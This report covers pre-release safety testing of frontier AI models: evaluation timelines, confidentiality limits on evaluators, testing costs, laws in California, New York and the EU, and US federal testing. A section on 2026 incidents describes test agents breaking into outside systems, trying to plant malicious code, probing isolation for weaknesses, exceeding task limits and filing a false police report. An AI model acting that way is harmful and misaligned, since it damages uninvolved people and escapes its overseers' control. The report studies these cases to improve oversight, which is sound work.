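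AISI often tests checkpoints that differ from the finished product. It received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before the release, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Getting a snapshot earlier gives evaluators more time but also lets the developer change the model for longer afterwards. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the one due for release, but nobody yet knows how close the resemblance has to be.

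METR has also run periodic exercises that cover companies' internal models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In the latest one, METR studied Anthropic's internal records for eleven weeks, received data on training and computing power, and interviewed staff. Infobae reports that Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 estimated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's estimate was 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

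### Time allowed and time needed

The EU Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days of testing appropriate for most test methods and severe risks. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, says only that 20 business days are "often necessary" for substantially new systems, so a shorter test of a minor update might still meet the standard.

The table compares eight evaluations with that standard. The dates and durations come from miclchen, except those for Opus 5.5, which come from Diario TI. The last column converts them into weekdays, ignoring public holidays.

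| Model | Evaluator | Reported time | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI | Access 7 days before release | 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 4 to 14 November | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
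| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 working days | 10 |

The median length of the evaluations on miclchen's list is six weekdays, less than a third of the standard. miclchen compiled the list with an AI model's help, checked only some of the entries, and left out evaluations of unknown length, so it may not be representative.

GPT-5 comes closest, with METR receiving its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before the release on 7 August. But METR shared preliminary results on 1 August, after only 16 weekdays. An evaluator who wants to influence a release has to report before the developer decides, so the useful period is shorter than the gap between first access and launch.

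Problems with the model can use up much of an evaluator's testing time. METR got its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November, which OpenAI confirmed as final on 11 November. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected nearly all of its published results after that warning, so it had two days to produce a first draft of them before sending OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

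How much time an evaluator needs depends on what the first tests show. AISI plans for three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If they suggest a worrying increase in ability, staff spend another one to two weeks on tailored prompts, new attacks and closer study of individual runs. A large increase calls for several weeks of work by experts and perhaps a study with human participants. If that last tier takes three weeks, all three tiers take about five weeks, longer than the 20 business days in the Code. AISI's three working days with Opus 4.6 would barely have covered the automated tests.

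AISI saves time by designing its tests and drafting the form of its report before it receives the model. Preparation helps less when a model behaves unexpectedly. Apollo Research received checkpoints of Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026, before the model's release on 5 February. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment, which was more useful to readers than a weak assurance would have been.

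### Who decides what the public learns

Evaluators who work with OpenAI before a release sign confidentiality agreements. In the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs, and any work the evaluator produces with them. The evaluator needs OpenAI's written approval to publish any of this. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

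These terms restrict evaluators more when a model stays internal than when it soon goes on sale. METR can freely publish the parts of its work on Sol that depend only on information that is now public. If OpenAI never releases a model, an evaluator might never be free to publish comparable work on it. One of the excerpts lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. Another makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so if OpenAI blocked a report, the evaluator might be unable to explain why.

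OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text of METR's report on Sol, and the company had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns that its evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public can rely on.

METR accepted the terms for several reasons. Developers can share more technical detail if they know it will stay confidential, and METR finds it very reasonable for them to check a report for accidental leaks. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review was for confidentiality, not for approving conclusions about safety, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. METR also wants to try ways of working with developers without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

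The arrangement for GPT-5 had been similar. Lucas Sato of METR listed what the organisation had left out of its public report, including details of the assurance checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and wrote that the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions. Readers can't see the missing material, so they have to trust METR on this. An informal understanding also offers little protection if a future finding threatens an important launch.

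Anthropic's terms for Opus 5.5 seem looser. According to Diario TI, the company could review METR's summary and propose changes before publication. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the longer study, and Infobae reports that it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

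Despite the cuts, METR still reached a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic. It published its report on accelerating progress while the company was preparing to go public and its chief executive was calling for a slower pace. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR publicly went further. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's safety policy, she thought the company had apparently already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Evaluators can therefore disagree with a developer under such terms, but outsiders have trouble judging who is right.

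When reviewers rely on evidence that readers can't see, they can mark which conclusions depend on it. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of a section in an Anthropic risk report, with an appendix describing how they differ. Anthropic had given METR a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to indicate wherever this non-public material influenced a conclusion. This helps readers see how much of the argument depends on material they can't check.

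Evaluators' need for access threatens their independence more than payment does. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free tokens. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment or credit toward using its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. But even an unpaid evaluator needs a developer's permission to test its next unreleased model, and so has a reason to avoid offending the developer. METR tested models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba without the companies' involvement because anyone could use the models, but it can't do that with an internal model.

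Apart from agreements with government testers, most outside evaluation depends on the developer's goodwill. As of April 2026, the European Commission had met Anthropic at least three times without getting access to Mythos Preview, according to a New York Times report cited in *How OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic's gated Claude Mythos* (Buntz, 2026). Developers can also ignore the results. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) argues that outside testing is of limited use if evaluators can't verify that a model is safe and the company has no obligation to listen to them.

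### The case for and against deeper access

Developers worry that deeper access could help someone steal a model or its design. Charnock and colleagues explain that log-probabilities can reveal details such as a model's size, and that activations and related data might let an attacker reconstruct some of its weights. Evaluators who work for several companies could also carry trade secrets from one to another, perhaps without realizing it.

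A developer can reduce some of these risks by offering fine-tuning and some internal data through its own servers, so evaluators never receive the weights. It can also limit accounts to a few weeks and record what evaluators do with them. For the most sensitive work, evaluators can come to the company's offices. The knowledge they take away is harder to control, so developers also rely on confidentiality agreements.

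A developer that logs all of an evaluator's queries could detect misuse more easily, but it would also see the tests and could train its models for them. AISI therefore wants guarantees that companies will not log its work, and it does not disclose its full methods to them. METR could read GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning only by forgoing "zero data retention", an arrangement under which OpenAI keeps no record of queries.

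Deeper access also takes up the time of staff already busy with a launch, who have to set up accounts, answer technical questions and supervise the work. A longer evaluation may also delay the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with evaluators and adopting standard terms, so the two sides don't have to negotiate each time. They also point out that richer access can save time, since log-probabilities give a precise result from fewer samples.

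Tests can produce dangerous material, such as a transcript with details about a pathogen or a reliable way around the model's filters. A dishonest evaluator could also use a version of the model without safeguards to help attack a computer network. OpenAI reports an accident in which a badly configured environment let its models reach the public internet during outside cybersecurity tests. It announced a review of its approach.

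Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a different reason for removing so much of METR's evidence. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that explaining exactly what was speeding up research would show other developers how to speed up theirs. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. His argument justifies withholding the evidence from competitors, but it is a weaker reason to withhold it from a second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality terms, who could tell the public whether METR had interpreted it correctly.

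Where deep access is impractical, evaluators can review the developer's own experiments. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outside groups have the equipment or expertise for such a large experiment, so OpenAI shared its methods and results with assessors over several weeks and asked for recommendations. In response, OpenAI changed the training process and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The assessors could find flaws, but they had to rely on OpenAI's data.

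## What does the testing cost, and what risks does it create?

Even tests much smaller than OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment can be expensive. Model usage is the easiest cost to look up, but it can be a small part of the total because evaluators also pay people to build the tasks, attempt them for comparison with the model, and check the results.

### Model usage

In their March 2026 study of hacking tasks, AISI and Irregular used large budgets because small ones understate what recent models can do. AISI's runs had a limit of 50 million tokens and cost about $10 on average, and always less than $60. Irregular limited its runs to 1,000 turns. Its average cost was under $1 for easier challenges, up to $20 for most harder ones, and close to $100 for a few. AISI points out that the expense comes from running many tasks many times.

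Newer models can cost far more per run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security. At that rate, a run that used 50 million tokens would cost about $115, more than ten times AISI's average in March. Costs also vary between runs of the same model. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that one successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

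Testing a model on a research problem can cost much more than testing it on a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in model usage. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review, but nobody had deployed it. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

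The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving 128-bit strength, for example, would cut the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴.

One success doesn't show how often the model and an expert would succeed, and ten attempts at $100,000 each would cost $1 million. But one success may be enough for a safety decision, because a government that wanted to forge signatures could easily afford $100,000.

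### People and time

Evaluators compare a model's attempts at tasks with those of skilled people, and these human baselines become very expensive when tasks are long. Two baselines for each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours take 3,200 expert hours, and one estimate puts the cost above $1 million. That is more than $310 an hour, which seems high, but failed attempts could help explain it. Only about half of the attempts in METR's HCAST collection succeeded. At that rate, two successful timings per task would take about 6,200 hours, if failures last as long as successes. At about $156 an hour, the pay implied by METR's figures for the NanoGPT speedrun, those hours would cost just under $1 million.

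Building a task can also cost more than running it. At the median prices, the 23 completed runs by the two Astra models on Zero Energy cost about $6,700 in total. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. If, hypothetically, five people had worked on it full-time at $10,000 a month each, their pay would have been $250,000, about 37 times the cost of the runs. AISI plans to reuse the range in a harder version, so some of that work should carry over.

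Grading a model's work can cost more than having the model do it. PaperBench, an OpenAI test, has an AI agent try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers and grades the work on 8,316 points. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs, estimates that attempting all 20 with OpenAI's older o1 model cost about $8,000 in usage. Grading cost $1,320 with a small model as the judge and would have cost about $16,600 with o1. A person who spent one minute on each point would need 139 hours. The small model is worth using only if it mostly agrees with experts, so someone still has to check a sample of its grades.

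Spending more does little to shorten a single long attempt. At the pace of its median run on Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra would need about 105 hours to use 500 million tokens. Evaluators can run many attempts at once, but each would still take more than four days. By comparison, AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

### A worked budget

Suppose an institute wants 100 new tasks that take a skilled person eight hours on average, and plans to give each model ten attempts at each task. Model usage costs:

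tasks × attempts × cost per attempt = 100 × 10 × $10 = $10,000

The table uses AISI's March average for a limit of 50 million tokens. The other figures are assumptions. Each task takes 20 hours to build at $100 an hour, and two people attempt it at $156 an hour. An expert paid $100 an hour reads the records of one attempt in ten, spending an hour on each. The estimate for a limit ten times higher has both usage and reading time growing tenfold.

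| Cost | 50 million tokens per attempt | 500 million tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Building the tasks, once | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Human baselines, once | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Model usage, per model | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Expert review, per model | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Total for the first model | $470,000 | $650,000 |
| Each further model | $20,000 | $200,000 |

Raising the token limit tenfold increases the cost of testing the first model by 38% but makes every later model ten times as expensive to test. An institute that tests six models would pay $570,000 with the smaller limit and $1.65 million with the larger one.

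Token usage would rise at most tenfold, because attempts that ended before 50 million tokens would use no more than before. The price per token could affect the total cost more. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $2.30 per million tokens, 1,000 attempts that each used the full 500 million tokens would cost $1.15 million for one model.

### How evaluators save money

Evaluators waste money when they repeat a task whose result is already clear. Suppose a model passes one task in all of its first ten attempts and another in five of ten. If all success rates were equally likely before testing, there is a 95% probability that the model's true success rate is between 72% and 100% on the first task, and between 23% and 77% on the second. Estimating the second rate as precisely as the first would take about 45 attempts in total.

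AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that applies this idea during a test. It tracks the range of likely success rates for each task and group of tasks, and stops sampling when the range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Otherwise, the test runs to its planned end. Its statistical model uses results on one task to help estimate success rates on others in the group, while allowing for differences between them.

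On public benchmarks, including mathematics, science questions and writing, AISI used the tool to cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the estimated scores. These tests are much shorter than an attack on a cyber range, and AISI acknowledges that the savings may be smaller when fewer repeats are planned. Someone who doubts the tool can first apply it to finished results, or have it report which runs it would have skipped while the full test continues.

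Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare. An evaluator who stops after three straight failures would give up on a model with a 20% success rate about half the time. Optstop therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. But this safeguard can't add attempts beyond the planned number, so a plan with too few attempts will still miss rare successes.

Testers can also save money by starting with cheap tests and running expensive ones only on the models that do well. This works best for question-and-answer benchmarks. According to Hugging Face, researchers cut the computation for HELM, a large collection of such tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still got nearly the same ranking of models. For agents, the best comparable saving was a factor of 2 to 3.5, achieved by keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had solved. This works well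 for ranking models, but it removes the hardest tasks, which are the ones that could show a new dangerous ability.

Large token budgets are worth paying for only where they still produce new successes. In the worked example, the institute could first run all 100 tasks with 50 million tokens for $10,000. If the model reliably solved 60 of them, repeating only the other 40 with 500 million tokens would cost at most $40,000, for a total of $50,000 instead of $100,000. The institute could save more by trying a few long attempts on each kind of task and dropping the kinds where the extra tokens don't help. However, progress may pause only because the test has no tasks of intermediate length.

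A better scaffold can save money too. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another, with a different scaffold and model, cost $171 and completed 42%. Evaluators who first try several scaffolds on a few tasks can avoid paying to run the wasteful ones on the whole set.

### Who can afford it

Frontier developers can afford all of this testing. Hugging Face estimates that training a frontier model costs $50 million to $100 million, so even the $1.15 million test would add only about 1% to 2% to that.

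Universities and small institutes can afford much less testing. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. Repeated runs matter because agents are inconsistent. On a customer service test, the success rate fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when an agent had to succeed in all eight. The leaderboard has paused tests of new models to work on reliability. Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost more than $150,000.

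These prices are from April 2026 and are mostly for older models. Usage costs can fall quickly, as they did on Zero Energy between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A university department could probably find $6,700 for the Astra runs, but it would struggle to spare a team of specialists for five months to build the range. METR avoids much of the usage cost because developers give it free tokens.

Smaller groups can still contribute by writing tasks in their own specialities, rechecking published records or developing methods on open-weight models. Sharing results would also save them money. Hugging Face complains that developers, academics and auditors often pay for the same tests because they publish only a final score, and recommends releasing the detailed records in a common format. Sharing is harder with internal models because evaluators usually have to keep the outputs confidential, so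 two institutes could each pay to run the same tests on the same model.

If only developers can afford enough test attempts, outsiders will have to rely on the developers' figures or publish less certain figures of their own. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

### When tests reached real people

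Testing can also harm people who aren't involved in it. To measure how well a model can attack computers, evaluators switch off its safeguards and give it tools and a difficult goal. In 2026, models repeatedly acted on systems that were not part of these tests.

| Who disclosed or confirmed it | When in 2026 | What happened | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Agents in an internal test broke into an outside company | Hugging Face and four accounts on other services |
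| Anthropic | 30 July to 9 September | Models entered real systems in four cases | Several outside organisations |
| AISI | 4 August | Agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the internet | An open-source project, its maintainer and other GitHub users |
| Meta | August | A model entered another company's systems | One company |
| Google | September | Gemini entered companies' systems | Three companies |
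| OpenAI | Late September | An agent in training reached the internet | The operator of an outside chatbot |

CNN reported the Meta case, and The Indian Express reported the Google case. The count of four Anthropic cases comes from the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes the first three, which Anthropic found by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Two of the organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. In one case, real machines downloaded and ran a malicious package that a model had published.

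OpenAI also disclosed a test it ran with Irregular in which a model attacked a real website that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. The evaluators had told the model that it had no internet access, but it did. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to one fault in a single test scenario. Several developers use the same few evaluators, so one configuration mistake can affect tests of different companies' models.

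AISI's incident differed because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge with seven models between 25 and 28 July. The 19 actions occurred in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, though it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

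These numbers are a poor guide to how often models would do such things elsewhere. Unauthorised actions occurred in 8% of AISI's runs, while Anthropic's review found three cases in 141,000 runs, or one in 47,000, but the two sets of tests used different models, tasks and levels of internet access. AISI's ten runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used material that earlier agents had left online. This is a security problem as well as a flaw in the measurement.

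AISI attributes the incident partly to its own choices. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits. The agents had not been told to leave outsiders alone, and no system monitored the test as it ran. But some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty instructions only partly explain the incident.

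Agents have also caused trouble outside hacking tests. A review of its models' activity that Anthropic began in July found that agents looking for information online had exploited websites, including some run by US government agencies. One agent sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a murder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*. Tightening security only for hacking tests would miss cases like these.

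### What evaluators changed

AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it on 28 July, told GitHub and others affected, and planned an independent review by METR. It also paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume that week. AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during tests, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work.

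The pause lasted about nine weeks, far longer than most outside evaluators get with a model before its release. A security failure can therefore keep an institute from testing several models, in addition to any harm it does. According to Mathur, AISI later kept the internet off in every run of Zero Energy.

OpenAI paused its most advanced training in September and restarted it on 1 October without live internet access. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes the new isolation for both training and testing. OpenAI used its strongest models to look for ways out. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company had kept a few connections after the Hugging Face attack for purposes such as record-keeping, and the models found weaknesses in almost every one. OpenAI fixed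 the weaknesses and now also monitors every internal use of a model with tools, because it no longer trusts isolation alone.

Anthropic cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations of its agents. It said it would drop some tests, move others offline, and run its internal agents on central systems with stronger isolation and more frequent checks. Irregular fixed the faulty scenario and described further work to document its set-ups and recheck its environments.

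The SC Media commentary recommends that contracts also require evaluators to record which configuration each test used. If an evaluator discovers a fault three months later, it can tell customers whether their tests were affected. The records would also help correct published scores, since a fault that connects a model to the internet may give the model access to test answers as well as to other people's computers.

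### Isolation and realism

AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers can look up documentation and download tools. A model cut off from the internet may do worse in a test than it would for an attacker, so full isolation can make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by putting the necessary tools and documents inside the test environment. OpenAI built an "offline world" of stored web pages for its agents and considers the live internet unnecessary for most evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Isolation can also make a score more accurate, because a model can't look up a published solution. The Zero Energy results show that an offline test can still reveal a dangerous ability.

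Stored pages are a weaker substitute when the task depends on how other people or live services respond. A model can't negotiate with a saved copy of a website, and a simulated customer may be easier to persuade than a real one. An artificial environment may also make the model more likely to suspect that it is being tested. If the model then acts recklessly because it thinks no real person can get hurt, an internet connection the evaluators overlooked becomes especially dangerous.

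A sensible default is to test hacking ability offline and treat success as strong evidence of that ability. If a model fails, the evaluator can check whether it lacked a tool or document that an attacker would have, add it and run the test again. A few questions need a live connection, and AISI now requires staff to justify that access. Staff could limit the connection to services whose owners have agreed to take part, with a monitor that can stop the run.

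## What do laws and government programmes require?

Developers still decide how most tests work and who learns the results. But California and the European Union now require some testing or reporting by law, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The American and British governments also test models under officially voluntary arrangements with companies. For a model that is never released, each rule's starting point matters most, because the rule covers the model only if its duties begin with training or internal use rather than release.

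### California

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations by a computer), including those used for later fine-tuning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that it intends to take past this threshold. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

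A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A model could do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, or by evading its developer's control. The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased weights, and reviews its assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

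The law doesn't require any particular test. Developers only have to describe whether and how they assess and manage these risks, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from shortly before the bill became law. But they must then do what they have described. If a company promises in its framework to run a hacking test before wide internal use, it breaks the law by skipping the test. The company can drop the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

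How much the public learns about the results depends on whether the company deploys the model. By the time it deploys a model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, which it can do in a system card. For internal use, the developer instead sends summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choice. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. According to the committee's analysis, lawmakers removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosures to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

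SB 53 counts a model as deployed, even if access is restricted, when the developer makes it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. METR could therefore test an internal model without the developer having to publish a report. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software, which goes beyond evaluating the model, so that arrangement probably did require a report. A developer that shelves a model before any outsider uses it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, does not have to publish one.

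Frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, including incidents during internal use. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a death caused by a stolen model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. If a model broke into another company's network and did $5 million of damage, the incident would probably fit none of the four kinds, unless the model had also deceived its developer.

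SB 53 gives the state another source of information about internal models by protecting employees responsible for assessing or managing these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state's Attorney General. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must each write an annual report that combines and anonymises details of the incidents and employee reports they have reviewed.

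### New York

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows the Californian law. An amendment gave it the same computing and revenue thresholds, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it would probably apply to a Californian company whose New York staff use an internal model.

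Large developers will send their summaries on internal use to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The default schedule is every three months, as in California, but developers need the office's agreement to use a different one, whereas in California they can choose it themselves. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has happened, a much shorter deadline than California's. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million.

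New York also bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a statement of their owners, offices and contact people. They must pay a share of the new office's costs, and the office will publish the names of the developers that have filed. The statement doesn't list a company's models or test results, so it doesn't show what the company has kept internal.

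The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's RAISE Act lacks California's protections for employees who report problems. But the act lets the new office write rules that require further reporting or publication, so New York could ask for more information about internal models without passing another law.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold than the American states do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the company must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft. The Commission has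 been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. It did not yet have that power in April, when it failed to get access to Mythos Preview.

Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or by another adequate method. Under the Code, they run light tests at chosen points throughout a model's life, including during training. They carry out a full risk assessment at least before placing the model on the market, and the 20 business days for outside evaluators serve as a guide to timing. They must also send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time the model is placed on the market. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later.

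A Model Report contains far more than the summaries that California requires. It includes all test results relevant to systemic risk, an account of how the company elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The public gets a shortened version, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

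The AI Office can also learn about unreleased models from the report on a released one. Under the Code, companies describe how they plan to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how more advanced models may differ from current ones. In their safety frameworks, they must estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any they have now. These are only forecasts, so the AI Office may learn that a stronger model is coming without seeing its test results.

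The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The $5 million break-in that would probably go unreported in California could therefore require a report in the EU within five days, if the Act covers the model.

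### Does the AI Act cover a model used only internally?

A company that plans to sell a model in the EU has duties while it is still developing it. Lawyers disagree about whether a company has such duties for a model it intends to keep for its own staff. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the arguments on both sides and concludes that the question is open.

The EU AI Act distinguishes between a model and a system, which is a model combined with the software people use to work with it. Article 2 covers companies that put a system "into service", which Article 3 defines to include supplying it "for own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, however, Article 2 mentions only placing them on the market, so read literally, it leaves out a model that nobody outside the company can get.

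Pistillo's main argument for including such models is that staff almost always use them through a chat window or a scaffold. This makes the model part of a system, which the company puts into service when it gives EU staff access. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model built into its provider's own system counts as placed on the market once the system is in service. The duties for models would then apply even though the company has sold nothing. Pistillo also thinks the opposite reading would be odd, because the Act would cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

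The best argument for the other side is probably in the same recital, in a passage that Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. It exempts a company's own model "in any case" if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The words "in any case" suggest that the exemption applies even when the model is part of a system. The Commission's FAQ similarly counts internal use as placing on the market if the process is essential for a product or service, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU.

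Much then depends on what "essential" means. The Act would cover a model that screens job applicants in Dublin, because it affects their rights. It is less clear whether the Act would cover a model that helps engineers write the company's next product. The company could argue that its engineers would manage without the model, and the Commission could reply that they have come to depend on it.

Companies might also rely on two exceptions for research. Article 2(8) exempts research, development and testing before a company sells a model or puts it into service. This covers early experiments, but Pistillo thinks it ends when staff start using the model for everyday work. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo considers this exception narrow, because the Act treats research aimed at products separately. He suggests, by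 analogy with EU chemicals law, that scientific research means laboratory-scale work under controlled conditions that is not aimed at a product. Under that definition, a small model trained to study deception would qualify, but a general-purpose model that helps to train its successor would not.

He acknowledges that the analogy has limits, because the particle collider at CERN is an enormous scientific project and a finding from pure research can end up in the next commercial model.

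Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question. Until it does, the Commission's reading is the best practical guide, because the Commission bases its enforcement on it. A company could strengthen its case for exemption by giving none of its staff in the EU access to the model, but the Act also covers some systems used outside the EU if people use the output in the EU.

### Federal testing in the United States

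The federal arrangements of 2026 mainly cover models that companies plan to release. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI made testing agreements with CAISI. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days include 20 to 22 weekdays, which is about as long as the EU Code's standard for outside testing. But 30 days is the maximum, so a company that offered three days would also be within the limit.

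The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, and neither the agreements with CAISI nor the accord that company heads signed in September is a statute. A company can still have good reasons to cooperate, because government testers may find a weakness that its own staff missed and can draw on secret information about attackers.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the US government is, in practice, licensing AI models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Companies may not feel free to refuse such requests after seeing a competitor lose its best models for 19 days.

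One forced withdrawal and one request show that the government can stop a release and is willing to do so, though they don't show that every developer needs permission to release a model. The order is therefore less voluntary in practice than its text suggests. An ordinary licensing system would at least have public criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not release information on the framework, so outsiders can't check what the government tests, what result would make it object, or whether any company has refused testing.

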